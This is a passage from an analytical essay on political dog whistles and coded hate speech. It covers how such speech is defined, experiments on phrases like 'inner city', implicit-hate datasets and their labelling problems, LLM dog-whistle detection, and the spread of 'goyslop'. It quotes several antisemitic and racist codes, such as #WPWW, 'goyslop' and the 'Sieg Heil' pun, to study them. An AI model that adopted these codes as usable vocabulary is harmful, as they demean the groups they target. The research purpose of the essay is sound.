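Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of politicians are evangelicals, that evangelicals use "wonder-working power" in one speech in 50, and that others use it in one in 1,000. A listener who knows this and hears the phrase will put the chance that the speaker is an evangelical at about 69%. A listener who has never heard the hymn sees no reason why evangelicals would use the phrase more than anyone else, so her estimate stays at 10%. The model also includes how listeners feel about each persona. Bush gains with listeners who recognise the evangelical persona and like it, and loses nothing with those who don't notice it.

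Henderson and McCready distinguish two types of dog whistle. A Type I, or identifying, dog whistle only signals the persona. A Type II, or enriching, dog whistle also adds to the message, as when "inner city" conveys "Black". Someone who slips a neo-Nazi catchphrase into a post about gardening may have revealed that he is a neo-Nazi, but the post does not obviously attack anyone. Most platforms' definitions of hate speech require an attack, so a Type I dog whistle could fall outside them even when every reader understands it.

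Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the same words can affect two audiences differently. *Understanding dogwhistles politics* (Torices, 2021) reports a 2015 study by Bethany Albertson that compared explicit religious appeals, implicit ones like Bush's, and similar messages without any religious reference. Members of the speaker's religious in-group found both kinds of religious appeal persuasive. Outsiders were not persuaded by the explicit appeal, but they found the implicit one as persuasive as the message without religion. This is the effect a politician would want from a dog whistle. However, the code in this study was harmless, and outsiders have much stronger reasons to object to a racist message if they notice it.

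A definition that follows audience understanding has to specify which audience. Torices separates the target audience from the "oblivious" audience, who miss the code, and the "mindful" audience, who catch it although it was not meant for them. Lee was a mindful listener. If the oblivious majority decides, no successful dog whistle is hate speech. If any one listener is enough, an innocent sentence becomes hate speech whenever someone misreads it as code. The target audience seems the best choice, but identifying it requires knowing whom the speaker meant to reach, which is again a question of intent.

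If meaning depends on what the audience understands, "states' rights" was harmless when said to the British audience, who missed the code. It could become hateful a week later if someone posted a recording and Americans listened to it, and a platform would then have to change its verdict on the same words.

### Effects that listeners do not notice

Many people influenced by racial appeals do not think of themselves as racist and would reject a message they recognised as racist. Saul argues that a covert dog whistle works on them by making their existing attitudes more active. She compares it to deception, which also tends to fail once the audience recognises what the speaker is trying to do.

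The best-known evidence concerns the phrase "inner city". As Saul describes it, Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley (2005) randomly split their subjects into two groups and asked whether they would rather spend money on new prisons or on antipoverty programmes. One group read about locking up "violent criminals" and the other about "violent inner city criminals". The researchers had already measured whether each person held negative stereotypes of Black people and whether they thought the justice system was racially fair. These attitudes were unrelated to the answers when the question omitted "inner city", but when it included the phrase, racial conservatives were more likely to choose prisons and racial liberals more likely to oppose them.

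The phrase linked people's answers to their racial attitudes rather than simply making people harsher. To take invented numbers, suppose that half of each group favours prisons under the plain wording, and that adding "inner city" moves racial conservatives to 65% and racial liberals to 35%. If the groups are the same size, overall support is still 50%, but the groups now differ by 30 points. This result is a serious problem for Stanley's claim that such words always carry a demeaning message, since some listeners became less supportive of prisons.

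Ismail White's experiment, published in 2007 and described by Khoo, is an even bigger problem for defining hate speech by effect. White measured participants' racial prejudice by asking how well words such as "hardworking" and "lazy" described Black and white people. Participants then read an invented news story about two congressmen debating welfare. Depending on the version, one congressman described food stamps and Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, as safety nets for many "African American", "inner city", "poor" or "American" families.

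Among white participants, prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most prejudiced were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least prejudiced, other things being equal. Prejudiced participants were more likely to oppose food stamps for "inner city" families than for "African American" ones. The usual explanation, which Khoo takes from political scientist Tali Mendelberg, is that coded wording gives listeners deniability too. They can oppose the programme and tell themselves that they are worried about crime or the economy.

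In White's story, the Democratic congressman said "inner city" while defending food stamps. If hate speech were defined as whatever makes racial prejudice count for more, his defence would qualify, but a plain attack on the programme might not. Words can also have this effect when the speaker has no racial aim. Quaranto notes that in some survey designs, the interviewers' questions produce it even though the interviewers do not fully know what the study is measuring.

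An experiment by Nicholas Valentino and colleagues (2002) raises the same worry about far more ordinary words. They showed people versions of a George W. Bush advertisement attacking "wasteful" government spending, with the same narration but different pictures. One version had neutral pictures, such as the Statue of Liberty and medical files. Another showed Black people receiving help while white people went without, and a third showed the Black recipients without the white comparison. A control group watched a nonpolitical advertisement.

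Racial resentment had little effect on which candidate the control group preferred. It mattered more for everyone who saw one of these versions of the Bush advertisement, and the neutral pictures had as strong an effect as the comparison of Black and white families. Saul takes this to show "very clearly" that "government spending" has become a covert dog whistle. That seems too quick because, unlike the control, the neutral version was a political advertisement. Its attack on Democrats might have reminded people of their party loyalties. Since Republicans tend to score higher on racial resentment than Democrats, this alone could have strengthened the link between resentment and candidate preference.

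In further versions, the pictures of Black people contradicted the stereotype, for example by showing families while the narrator praised hard work. The link between racial attitudes and the vote then disappeared. Whether the same narration brought out racial attitudes therefore depended on the pictures. A classifier given only the transcript could not have told the versions apart.

Saul also relies on Mendelberg's finding that the effect fades when people notice it. During the 1988 campaign, voters high in racial resentment leaned more towards Bush the more they saw of the Horton advertisement. This pattern weakened after Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, called the advertisement racist. Mendelberg found something similar in experiments, which are a more controlled test than an election campaign. Resentment had a sizable relationship to policy preferences after an implicitly racial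 advertisement and none after an explicit one.

It is not clear that a racist message still fails when its target audience recognises it. Saul had first thought so, but by 2018, after Trump's election, she was no longer convinced. O'Donnell (2020), in *When Code Words Aren't Coded*, points out that politicians now often make quite explicit racist appeals, and that the standard account, on which they must rely on coded language, cannot explain why these work. The success of coded language also depends on listeners' biases, racial resentment and background, as Fus-Holmedal (2026) notes in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*. The "inner city" experiments are about twenty years old, so the phrase may not have the same effect on listeners now.

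The philosopher Luca Rappuoli accepts that overt and covert dog whistles differ, but complains that Saul gives no theoretical account of the difference. According to the *Introduction*, he supplies one by extending Khoo's theory. In both cases, listeners hold the belief that lets them infer the message, but they have conscious access to that belief only when the dog whistle is overt. This would explain why listeners to a covert dog whistle don't realise they have received a message, and why they become less inclined to draw the inference once someone makes them aware of the belief.

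Rappuoli is right that a label is not an explanation, but his own explanation fits "inner city" rather badly. Most Americans could readily say that many Black people live in inner cities, but they don't notice that this belief is affecting their views on prisons. If so, overt and covert dog whistles differ in whether listeners are aware of the influence, and listeners may be fully aware of the belief itself.

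### What each kind of meaning would require a definition to prove

A hate-speech definition that appeals to meaning has to rest on at least one of these four, and each calls for different evidence.

| Kind of meaning | What someone would have to prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The speaker knew the covert meaning and chose the words to convey it | Drafts, admissions, the speaker's other statements, and sometimes an otherwise baffling choice of words |
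| Shared code | A group regularly uses the words this way in situations like this one | Many uses of the term, with their contexts |
| Audience understanding | A specified audience took the speaker to be conveying the message | Replies, or a survey of that audience |
| Effect | The words made listeners' attitudes towards the group matter more, and the listeners did not notice | An experiment that randomly varies the wording |

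Intent is the hardest kind of meaning to establish from a text, and even insiders' accounts can be ambiguous. Saul opens her paper with Lee Atwater, a Republican strategist, describing how politicians moved from open slurs to "forced busing" and "states' rights", and then to talk of tax cuts. His account is close to a confession, but on whether the newer talk was about race, he said "subconsciously maybe that is part of it", and then added that he wasn't saying that.

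Still, some texts give evidence of intent. A modern politician has almost no ordinary reason to announce that he opposes the Dred Scott decision, so it is reasonable to suspect a code when he does. A mention of inner cities is weaker evidence, because politicians have plenty of ordinary reasons to make one. The ratio of *u* to *v* in the formula above measures this difference. The more often people with the hateful persona use a phrase compared with everyone else, the stronger the evidence its use provides. A machine could estimate that ratio for a given platform if it had enough posts by authors it could already classify. The result would be a probability about the author and would not settle what the author was doing in a particular post.

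Audience understanding is easier to observe, at least in part. A classifier can use the replies under a post, and several replies that spell out the covert meaning are good evidence that some readers understood it. A lack of such replies is much weaker evidence that readers missed it, because people who recognise and enjoy a code have a reason not to explain it in public. The people who reply also may not be the audience that the definition refers to.

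No one can tell from a single text whether it affected listeners without their noticing. Asking them won't help much, since they didn't notice the effect and the question may remove it. Researchers can measure a phrase's average effect on a sample of people, but a moderator who applied that average to every use would again be judging the wording.

The shared code is the easiest of the four for outsiders to document, although they need many texts to do it. For each dog whistle in their glossary, Mendelsohn and colleagues recorded its register, its type, the persona it signals and an explanation from a linked source. They also included at least one real example, noting who was speaking, when, and in what situation. A language model can use such a record to recognise that a term has a covert meaning.

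A model cannot determine from the record of past usage whether a new post uses a word in its coded or ordinary sense. Even if thousands of antisemitic posts showed that some people use "bankers" to mean Jews, a farmer who blames bankers for a foreclosure would still be using the word in its ordinary sense. Classifying his post as coded would require something in the post or the thread that the ordinary sense doesn't explain, such as a claim that the bankers are loyal only to their own people.

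## How datasets of implicit hate turn meaning into labels

Researchers training a classifier to distinguish the antisemitic use of "bankers" from the farmer's literal use need examples of both, and someone has to label each example. They then score the classifier by how often it agrees with those labels. The classifier therefore learns the definition of hate speech that the labellers applied, even if the researchers' paper states a different one.

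Research on implicit hate speech has relied heavily on three datasets from 2019 to 2022. The models originally tested on them are obsolete, but researchers have kept using the data to train and score newer models.

### Finding texts with hidden hatred in them

Implicit hate is hard to collect because it contains no slurs to search for. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) looked where they expected people to be offensive. They took 44,671 posts from Twitter, Reddit, and hate communities such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Most of the Reddit posts came from forums for offensive jokes, so much of the hatred is not very hidden.

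To find subtler material for *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) started with the Southern Poverty Law Center's list of American hate groups and chose the three most-followed Twitter accounts for each of eight ideologies, from neo-Nazi to black separatist. This gave them 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets that contained words typical of each ideology, then dropped any that an older classifier called offensive or that contained a term from two lists of swear words and slurs. In effect, they used a wording-based definition to remove the easy cases, so any hatred left in the tweets had to come from their meaning.

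Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built the third dataset, *ToxiGen*, by having GPT-3 rather than people write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. To get hateful statements about a group, they gave GPT-3 a list of hateful statements about it to continue, and they used lists of harmless statements to get harmless ones. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a program called ALICE to fool an existing hate-speech classifier. At each step, ALICE gave equal weight to GPT-3's probability for the next word and to the classifier's probability for the wrong verdict. Hateful prompts therefore led to text that the classifier rated harmless, and harmless prompts led to text that it rated hateful.

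A text's meaning can depend partly on its source. One tweet in Latent Hatred reads, "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". Because a hate group posted it, ElSherief and colleagues read it as a complaint that Disney hires non-white people. If a trade union had posted the same words, they would be a complaint about outsourcing. But the annotation form showed annotators each tweet's text and not the account that posted it, so they had to judge its meaning without the best evidence.

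### What the annotators had to decide

ElSherief and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label whether each tweet attacked people for their protected characteristics explicitly, implicitly or not at all. The instructions used Twitter's definition of hate speech and explained implicit hate speech with Lee Atwater's remarks about moving from slurs to "states' rights". Pointing out racism did not count as hate speech under the instructions, a sensible exemption for referential use.

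The labelling instructions give "He Told The World: The Immortal Words of Adolf Hitler" as an example of implicit hate speech, but the tweet doesn't attack any group. It is closer to what Henderson and McCready call a Type I dog whistle, which only reveals what sort of person is speaking. Workers who followed the example would have labelled some tweets as hateful because the author seemed to be a Nazi, even though they were asked about attacks.

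Three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its final label. They labelled 933 tweets as explicit hate, 4,909 as implicit hate and 13,291 as neither.

Sap and colleagues asked workers a longer series of questions: whether a post could offend anyone, whether the author meant to offend, which group it concerned, what it implied about that group, and whether the author might belong to the group. These questions at least separate intent from how a post comes across. In one post, the writer jokes that he can't pronounce the names of Korean artists. The post is annotated as offensive but not intended to offend, and as implying that Koreans "have weird names". It would not count as hateful under a definition based on intent. A single label of "hateful" or "not hateful" would not have shown that the post's intent and its effect were judged differently.

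Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled most of ToxiGen without asking human readers. They counted a statement as hateful if they had prompted GPT-3 with hateful examples to produce it. They checked this method on 250 statements, half written with ALICE and half without. People judged the statement harmful for only 67.7% of the hateful prompts without ALICE, and for 40.3% with it. The labels were much more reliable for harmless prompts, where people agreed with 95.2% and 92.1% of them. The check covered only 62 hateful prompts, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that about a third of the statements labelled hateful and made without ALICE are not hateful to a human reader.

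The noisy labels were still useful for training. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained two existing classifiers further on ToxiGen, and the classifiers generally got better at detecting hate in human-written datasets. Such noise is a bigger problem when researchers use the labels to score a model, because the model loses points for correctly calling a mislabeled statement harmless.

| Dataset | Who or what decided the main label | Kind of meaning the label records |
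|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | Three crowdworkers per post | Audience understanding, with a separate guess about intent |
| Latent Hatred | A majority of three crowdworkers | Audience understanding, where the audience is mostly outsiders |
| ToxiGen | The prompt that produced the statement | None of the four; the closest thing is what the researchers meant GPT-3 to write |

As with toxicity scorers, any dog whistle that the annotators of Latent Hatred missed was labelled harmless. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best model had failed to detect, and found that 15% contained coded symbols such as #WPWW ("white pride world wide"), which the annotators had recognised. This kind of analysis cannot find any codes that the annotators also missed, and a model that detected one would get a worse score for it.

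### Writing down the implied statement

Two of the datasets also include written statements of what a text implies. In Sap and colleagues' leading example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women candidates are less qualified. Workers who thought a post might be offensive to a group wrote two to four stereotypes in a fixed pattern, such as "women are ...". The corpus contains about 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and an implication.

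ElSherief and colleagues used the same pattern but told annotators beforehand that the tweet "has been categorized as 'implicit hate speech'". The annotators then had to name the group and state what the tweet implied about it, without copying its words. Being told that a tweet is hateful makes it much easier to find a hateful message in it. An annotator who saw nothing wrong with the Disney tweet would still have to come up with a hateful message for it. The implied statements are therefore poor evidence that the tweets were hateful, because they show what a person can read into a tweet after assuming that it is hateful.

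The pattern also distorts some messages. One author wished for "a man with a gun" and told white people to wake up because "they hate us". The recorded implication, "non-whites hate whites", omits the threat.

ElSherief and colleagues hoped that software could show users what a post implies before they publish it, so that they might reconsider. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, could already produce plausible statements of this kind after training on the dataset. The warning might work for someone who really is sneering at Mexicans. But if a model is trained only on the implications of hateful tweets, its training data contains no examples where the right answer is that a post implies nothing.

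### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about these texts. All three workers gave the same answer for 45.6% of the tweets in Latent Hatred, and at least two agreed on 95.3%. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate a separate sample of 792 ToxiGen statements and found full agreement on 55.2%.

Percentage agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. In Social Bias Frames, pairs of workers agreed 94% of the time on whether an author belonged to the group a post was about. But only about 5% of answers to this question were "yes", so two workers answering at random in those proportions would agree about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17 on this question, 0.46 on whether the author meant to offend, and 0.51 on whether the post was offensive. Sap and colleagues point out that their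 average of 0.45 is well above the 0.22 in an earlier study of hate speech, but agreement at this level is still a weak basis for judging a particular post.

Take an invented post that 60% of potential annotators would call hateful. If *p* is that share, a random panel of three will label the post hateful by majority vote with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

which is about 65% when *p* is 0.6. About one panel in three would have chosen the opposite label. A model that gets this post "wrong" may just be siding with a different panel.

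Researchers can handle such disagreement by training annotators to apply one definition and treating dissent as error. ElSherief and colleagues leaned toward this approach, accepting only workers who scored at least 90% on a short test of the difference between explicit and implicit hate. It suits a platform that wants everyone to enforce one rule the same way. Alternatively, researchers can ask people for their own views and keep all the answers, so that a model learns to predict that, say, 60% of readers would find a post hateful. This better records how audiences understand a post, but someone still has to decide whether 60% is enough to take it down.

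Neither majority voting nor averaging works very well for coded terms. Annotators may disagree about #WPWW because only some of them know what it stands for, whereas disagreement about a rude joke may reflect different standards. If only one of three annotators knows the code, the other two outvote her, and averaging records her knowledge as a minority opinion. A lone dissenter may also be imagining a code. Researchers could check by asking her to name the code and say where she had seen it, but they can't tell from a multiple-choice answer.

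### Who the annotators are

Latent Hatred contains good evidence that labels change when the annotators do. ElSherief and colleagues wanted to sort the 4,909 implicit tweets into six categories, such as threats, irony and white grievance. Crowdworkers agreed less than 30% of the time, so the researchers hired three research assistants and trained them over seven practice rounds. The assistants could also answer "not hate", and the researchers dropped the tweets that got this answer. This left 4,153 tweets, which means the assistants rejected about 15% of those that a majority of crowdworkers had called implicit hate.

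Training did not remove the disagreement. The assistants' kappa was 0.61 on a test of 150 tweets and 0.55 on a second test halfway through the work. For irony, kappa fell from 0.40 to 0.31. Outside these tests, only one assistant categorized each tweet.

Annotators' race and politics could also affect the labels. Of the workers who labelled Social Bias Frames, 82% were white and 4% were Black. High agreement within such a pool would not show that Black readers agreed with it about jokes at their expense. A proper test would give the same posts and instructions to people of different backgrounds and compare their answers. The survey behind Chance and Chang's work on reclaimed slurs instead asked only members of the relevant communities. That makes sense for slurs, which their targets know well, but the people who know a dog whistle best are the bigots who use it, and they are unlikely to answer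 honestly.

### A glossary compiled by outsiders

Mendelsohn and colleagues faced this problem when they compiled their glossary. They describe themselves as outsiders to nearly all the groups whose codes they recorded and adversaries of many. Members of those groups could have checked the entries but had good reason not to, so the researchers drew their material from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and wikis written by volunteers, particularly RationalWiki's lists of alt-right and anti-transgender vocabulary.

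This hardly matters for terms invented by internet racists when nobody disputes what they mean, but it matters more for an entry like "sex-based rights". The glossary lists the phrase as transphobic and gives its covert meaning as "Trans people threaten cis women's rights" ("cis" means not transgender). The explanation comes from a blog post by a critic of the phrase, and the example is a 2020 tweet by J.K. Rowling. People who use the phrase tend to say openly that some of women's rights depend on sex and that some transgender demands conflict with them. They would deny that the message is covert or hateful. Their critics reply that the respectable wording makes hostility to trans people acceptable. A researcher who uses the glossary as an answer key has taken the critics' side, perhaps without noticing.

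Mendelsohn and colleagues used the glossary as an answer key in their test of GPT-3. They gave the model 480 forms of the dog whistles with 12 prompts each, and the first author compared all 5,760 answers with the glossary. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some asked what a term "secretly" means. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the covert meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
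|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the covert meaning of 80.3% of the dog whistles at least once, so it had often learned the meaning but needed the right prompt to produce it. It gave the covert meaning in 56.0% of its answers about terms from mainstream politics, but in only 29.4% of those about internet slang. When asked to list dog whistles, it named 153 of the 340, including 69.4% of the political terms and 12.9% of the slang.

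These results don't independently confirm the glossary, because GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the public internet, which is also where the glossary's entries came from. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised articles exposing these expressions. The better results for political terms fit that explanation, since journalists write about them more.

A model can also reach the expected verdict for the wrong reason, and a test that scores only the verdict would count the answer as correct. In a small trial with GPT-4, Mendelsohn and colleagues used a post containing the phrase "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 correctly connected the post with white supremacy, but it missed the phrase and made up a false explanation.

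### Separating coded uses from innocent ones

Knowing that "soy" can be an insult to liberal men does not tell you whether a given post is about tofu. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, set out to collect real examples of the coded uses. They built the dataset in four steps:

1. They searched speeches in the US Congress since 1900 and comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums for terms in the glossary, and found about 7.1 million matches.
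2. They drew a random sample of about 100,000.
3. They told GPT-4 the covert meaning of each term, showed it a batch of passages containing the term, and asked which ones used it as a dog whistle.
4. They asked three times and kept only the passages that GPT-4 called coded every time.

This left 16,550 passages. The share kept, about 17%, doesn't measure how often the terms are coded across all uses, because GPT-4 will have missed some coded uses, and Kruk and colleagues excluded or cut back terms with very many innocent uses, such as "federal reserve" in Congress.

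The researchers first tested the method on 124 passages that two of them had labelled by hand, covering 13 terms in both coded and innocent uses. When three judgements agreed, they reported, 95.7% of the passages that GPT-4 called coded were coded. When they checked 400 passages from the finished dataset, that share was only 85.3%.

A lower share of coded passages could explain that drop, even if GPT-4 got no worse at the task. If half the passages in the trial were coded and GPT-4 caught them all, a precision of 95.7% means it wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the innocent ones. With the same error rates, precision would fall to 85.3% if only 21% of passages were coded, which is a plausible share for the Reddit and Congress sample.

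Kruk and colleagues raise the 85.3% to 89.4% by counting passages in which a term had a covert meaning missing from the glossary. For example, they found "terrorist" used against liberals rather than Muslims. The Reddit comment they use to illustrate this complains that a film made a Ninja Turtles character seem gay, and ends, "The terrorists have truly won." That line is a stock joke about trivial setbacks, and "terrorists" is probably not code for anyone here. The higher figure therefore seems a little too high.

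Most of the remaining errors were referential or unintentional uses, in which the covert meaning was supposedly present but the speaker wasn't trying to demean anyone. Kruk and colleagues give the example of Cynthia McKinney, a member of Congress who in 2001 reported a fear among Muslims that America was "poised to turn its terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". GPT-4 flagged this as a dog whistle, although she was drawing attention to prejudice against Muslims. This is the same mistake as flagging someone who quotes a slur to condemn it. It seems especially likely with coded terms, because people who write about a code have to mention both the term and the group it targets.

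In the contrasting example, from 2003, Senator Robert Byrd warned of "an increased threat at the hands of terrorists lying in wait". Kruk and colleagues say that he intentionally used the word "terrorists" to mean that Muslims as a whole are a threat. But the sentence makes sense as a warning about terrorists, and nothing in the passage shows that he had a low opinion of Muslims, though he may have. If this is a clear case of an intentional dog whistle, many of the passages the researchers accepted as coded may be innocent too.

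### How well ordinary readers do

Kruk and colleagues also had 62 Mechanical Turk workers make 720 judgements on 100 passages, half of them coded. The workers were right about whether a dog whistle was present 66.8% of the time. They picked the right term 49.0% of the time and the right meaning 47.3%, each from a list of seven options. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 85.0% on whether a dog whistle was present. Google's Gemini, given a few examples, had the best result on meanings, at 73.5%.

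The models' scores don't show that they understand dog whistles better than people do, because a word list, which involves no understanding, would also have beaten the human workers. Of the 100 passages, 50 used a glossary term as coded language, 25 used one innocently and 25 contained none. A word list built from the glossary would have misclassified only the 25 innocent uses, for an accuracy of 75%.

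The low human score is also roughly what we should expect if the passages were dog whistles, since most listeners are supposed to miss them. The labels in Latent Hatred came from the same kind of worker, who may also have missed dog whistles.

Kruk and colleagues suspected that people's ability to recognise a code depends on the communities they belong to. They recruited a politically mixed group of 24 liberals, 22 conservatives and 12 moderates, but it was too small to test this.

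GPT-3.5's performance varied with the definition of "dog whistle" in its prompt. Kruk and colleagues tried five published definitions, and the share of answers with both the right term and the right meaning ranged from 34.1% with Merriam-Webster's to 41.9% with Wikipedia's. They chose Wikipedia's, partly because it made the model least likely to answer that there was no dog whistle. That criterion is reasonable for people looking for examples, but a platform that used it would bias its model toward reporting dog whistles.

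### Newer models on the old labels

Latent Hatred is still a standard test, and newer models often disagree with its labels. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Without examples, it had a precision of 58.4% and a recall of 76.0%. Adding eight labelled tweets to each prompt, chosen because they concerned similar groups or used similar words, raised precision to 68.3% and recall to 77.7%.

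Some of that gain may come from learning these annotators' habits rather than from recognizing hatred better. One of the remaining errors in Kim and Lee's paper is the tweet "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which is labeled "hate". The model answered that the tweet was a personal opinion about refugees and did not promote discrimination. That answer counts as wrong because it differs from the label, though many people would agree with it. Others would say that refusing sympathy to a whole group of desperate people is contempt.

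Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, trained several models on a number of datasets. The best, a small open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-20b, was 93.2% accurate on sentences from Stormfront but only 75.7% accurate on Latent Hatred. On the original crowdworkers' labels for Latent Hatred, labeling every tweet as not hateful would be right about 69% of the time. This comparison is rough, because Nge and colleagues count 34,183 tweets in the corpus and ElSherief and colleagues counted 22,584. Models can also score low on these datasets because they flag too many posts as hateful. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, found that two older open models flagged many posts that annotators had judged harmless.

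These scores do not show whether current models can tell a coded use of a word from an innocent one. Testing that requires examples of both uses of the same word, which Latent Hatred was not designed to provide. Kruk and colleagues designed their 124 passages to provide them, but the passages cover only 13 terms, the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the prompt gave the covert meaning in advance. The results are very weak evidence that a model can judge a word like "cosmopolitan" correctly. A better test would use many more words, include people discussing the codes, and keep innocent uses as common as they are on a real platform.

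### What "correct" means when nobody asked the speaker

In all of this work, an answer counts as correct if it matches a label someone assigned. Nobody asked the hate groups what their tweets meant, or Byrd what he meant by "terrorists". Asking would not have helped much with dishonest speakers, who would have denied any hateful meaning.

This is fine if hate speech depends on how the audience understands it, because the speaker then has no special authority. Three crowdworkers are a small sample, but researchers can fix that by asking more people from the audience that the definition specifies.

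If hate speech depends on a shared code, annotators who know the group well can supply the evidence. Some of the unintentional uses that Kruk and colleagues counted as errors would then be correct, and their precision would be somewhat higher than 89.4%.

Under an intent definition, it could be much lower, because the accepted passages are themselves guesses about intent. For example, Kruk and colleagues included attacks on "bankers" in the dataset, while acknowledging that the Populists may not have known they were using a code. The problem is worse for ToxiGen, because GPT-3 wrote the statements, so there was no speaker whose intent could make a label right. Hartvigsen and colleagues still asked annotators whether the writer had probably meant harm. They also asked how harmful each statement would be if a person had written it and if an AI had. The average ratings were about the same, which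 suggests that the annotators judged the text and paid little attention to who might have written it.

In a few cases, there is better evidence of what a speaker meant than an annotator's guess. White supremacists on 4chan openly planned to replace slurs with the names of technology companies, and leaked chats or later confessions sometimes reveal a speaker's intent. Researchers could build a test from posts like these, paired with innocent posts by people who had clearly never heard of the code. The test would be small and would over-represent bigots whose intentions had been exposed. But a model that did badly on it would be getting speakers' intentions wrong, not just disagreeing with annotators about them.

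## When a word becomes coded hate and when it stops being so

A label that is right for a word in one year can be wrong in another. The earliest passage in Kruk and colleagues' dog-whistle dataset comes from a congressional speech of June 1900, but GPT-4 judged it using a covert meaning from a glossary published in 2023. If the code arose after the speech, the speaker can't have been using it. Coded terms can also take on harmless uses. A term that only bigots used in 2019 may be what teenagers call a burger by 2026. A definition that follows meaning therefore has to specify the date from which a word counts as hateful and whose uses count.

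### The life of a coded term

Most coded terms that last go through four stages, though many die early and some skip a stage.

1. Coinage: members of a group invent a word, or give an old word a second meaning.
2. Spread: other people pick the word up, often without learning the covert meaning.
3. Exposure: journalists, campaigners or opponents explain the code in public.
4. Wearing out or absorption: people drop the term because the code no longer works, or so many people use it innocently that it becomes ordinary speech.

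The verdict at each stage depends on which of the four kinds of meaning the definition follows.

| Stage | Intent | Shared code | Audience understanding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinage | Hateful when the inventors use it to send the message | A code only once the group uses it regularly | Hateful to the group, obscure or innocent to everyone else | Probably none on outsiders |
| Spread | Hateful from people who mean it, innocent from people who don't | Hateful in settings where the group uses it, ordinary elsewhere | Depends on who is reading | Unknown without an experiment |
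| Exposure | Unchanged, but speakers find it harder to claim ignorance | Still a code, though no longer a secret one | Hateful to many more readers, even when the speaker is innocent | May weaken once listeners notice it |
| Wearing out or absorption | Rarely hateful | Lapses if the group drops it, but can survive beside the ordinary use | Innocent to most readers | Probably little |

When a newspaper explains a code, more readers understand it as hateful, so more uses count as hate speech under the definition based on audience understanding. But if Mendelberg is right that racial appeals become less effective once people notice them, fewer uses count under the definition based on effect.

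### The "lexical laundering" study

Benzoni's August 2026 study for ISD focuses on how terms spread. It uses the roughly 305,000 posts that ISD collected between September 2025 and March 2026 and that its language model classified as antisemitic after a keyword search. The model applied one of several competing definitions of antisemitism.

On samples that people had labelled by hand, the model had an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

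F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Benzoni gives only a combined score of 0.87, which could mean that precision and recall were both 87%, or that precision was 80% and recall 95%. If the samples were typical, about 40,000 of the 305,000 posts would be wrongly classified in the first case and about 61,000 in the second.

The comparisons between platforms are even rougher, because some platforms let researchers collect nearly every matching post and others only a small part. ISD also kept just 20 percent of the posts it collected from several of the largest sources, including 4chan. About a quarter of the remaining posts came from 4chan, and Benzoni estimates that the true share is closer to 60 percent. Multiplying the 4chan posts by five without adjusting the other sources gives about the same figure, but ISD had cut some of those sources too, so the estimate may be too high.

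Benzoni calls it "lexical laundering" when fringe vocabulary enters mainstream speech, keeps its original meaning for an in-group, and becomes more deniable as it spreads. Regulars on 4chan's politics board who also post on X bring the words to X. Less radical X users pick them up second-hand, and repetition makes the words sound normal. Benzoni grants that all slang spreads this way, but says these words carry "a compressed conspiracy".

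In the laundering metaphor, the money is still stolen whoever holds it, but it is much less obvious that a word still carries a conspiracy theory when neither the speaker nor the listener has heard of the theory. In the definition, Benzoni claims only that the meaning survives for an in-group, so the word could still mean something harmless to everyone else.

### "Goyslop"

Benzoni's main example of a fully laundered term is "goyslop", which joins "goy", the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, to "slop". Users of 4chan and similar boards used it for fast food and school lunches, which they believed Jews were promoting to keep everyone else unhealthy. The word stayed almost entirely on such forums through 2023, then surged in late 2025, mostly on X. It spread partly through the Make America Healthy Again movement, whose supporters already blamed elites for processed food and seed oils.

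The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Florida's anti-Israel GOP candidate James Fishback is railing against 'goyslop'* (2026) describes a campaign speech that made the word a political story. Fishback, who was seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Florida, said that anyone who wanted children to fail would feed them "the absolute goyslop in our cafeterias". The crowd laughed and applauded, and he added, "And that is on gentile, OK?"

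The Jewish Telegraphic Agency found no record of anyone else using "on gentile", so it isn't a shared code. But it is better evidence than "goyslop" of what Fishback knew, because someone who follows that word with a joke about gentiles presumably knows what "goy" means. He later told another crowd that he didn't know what the term was, then, according to Benzoni, said he had used it "because it was funny". Those explanations don't fit together very well. Still, he could know the word without believing that Jews are ruining school lunches, and he denies being antisemitic.

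Other people don't know the word's history. The writer Ashley Reese reported seeing someone who thought the "goy" in "goyslop" combined "gay" and "soy". Even people who know the history use the word in different ways. Ben Shapiro, a Jewish conservative commentator, accused the broadcaster Tucker Carlson of "goyslop" for claiming that Jews want non-Jews to die for Israel.

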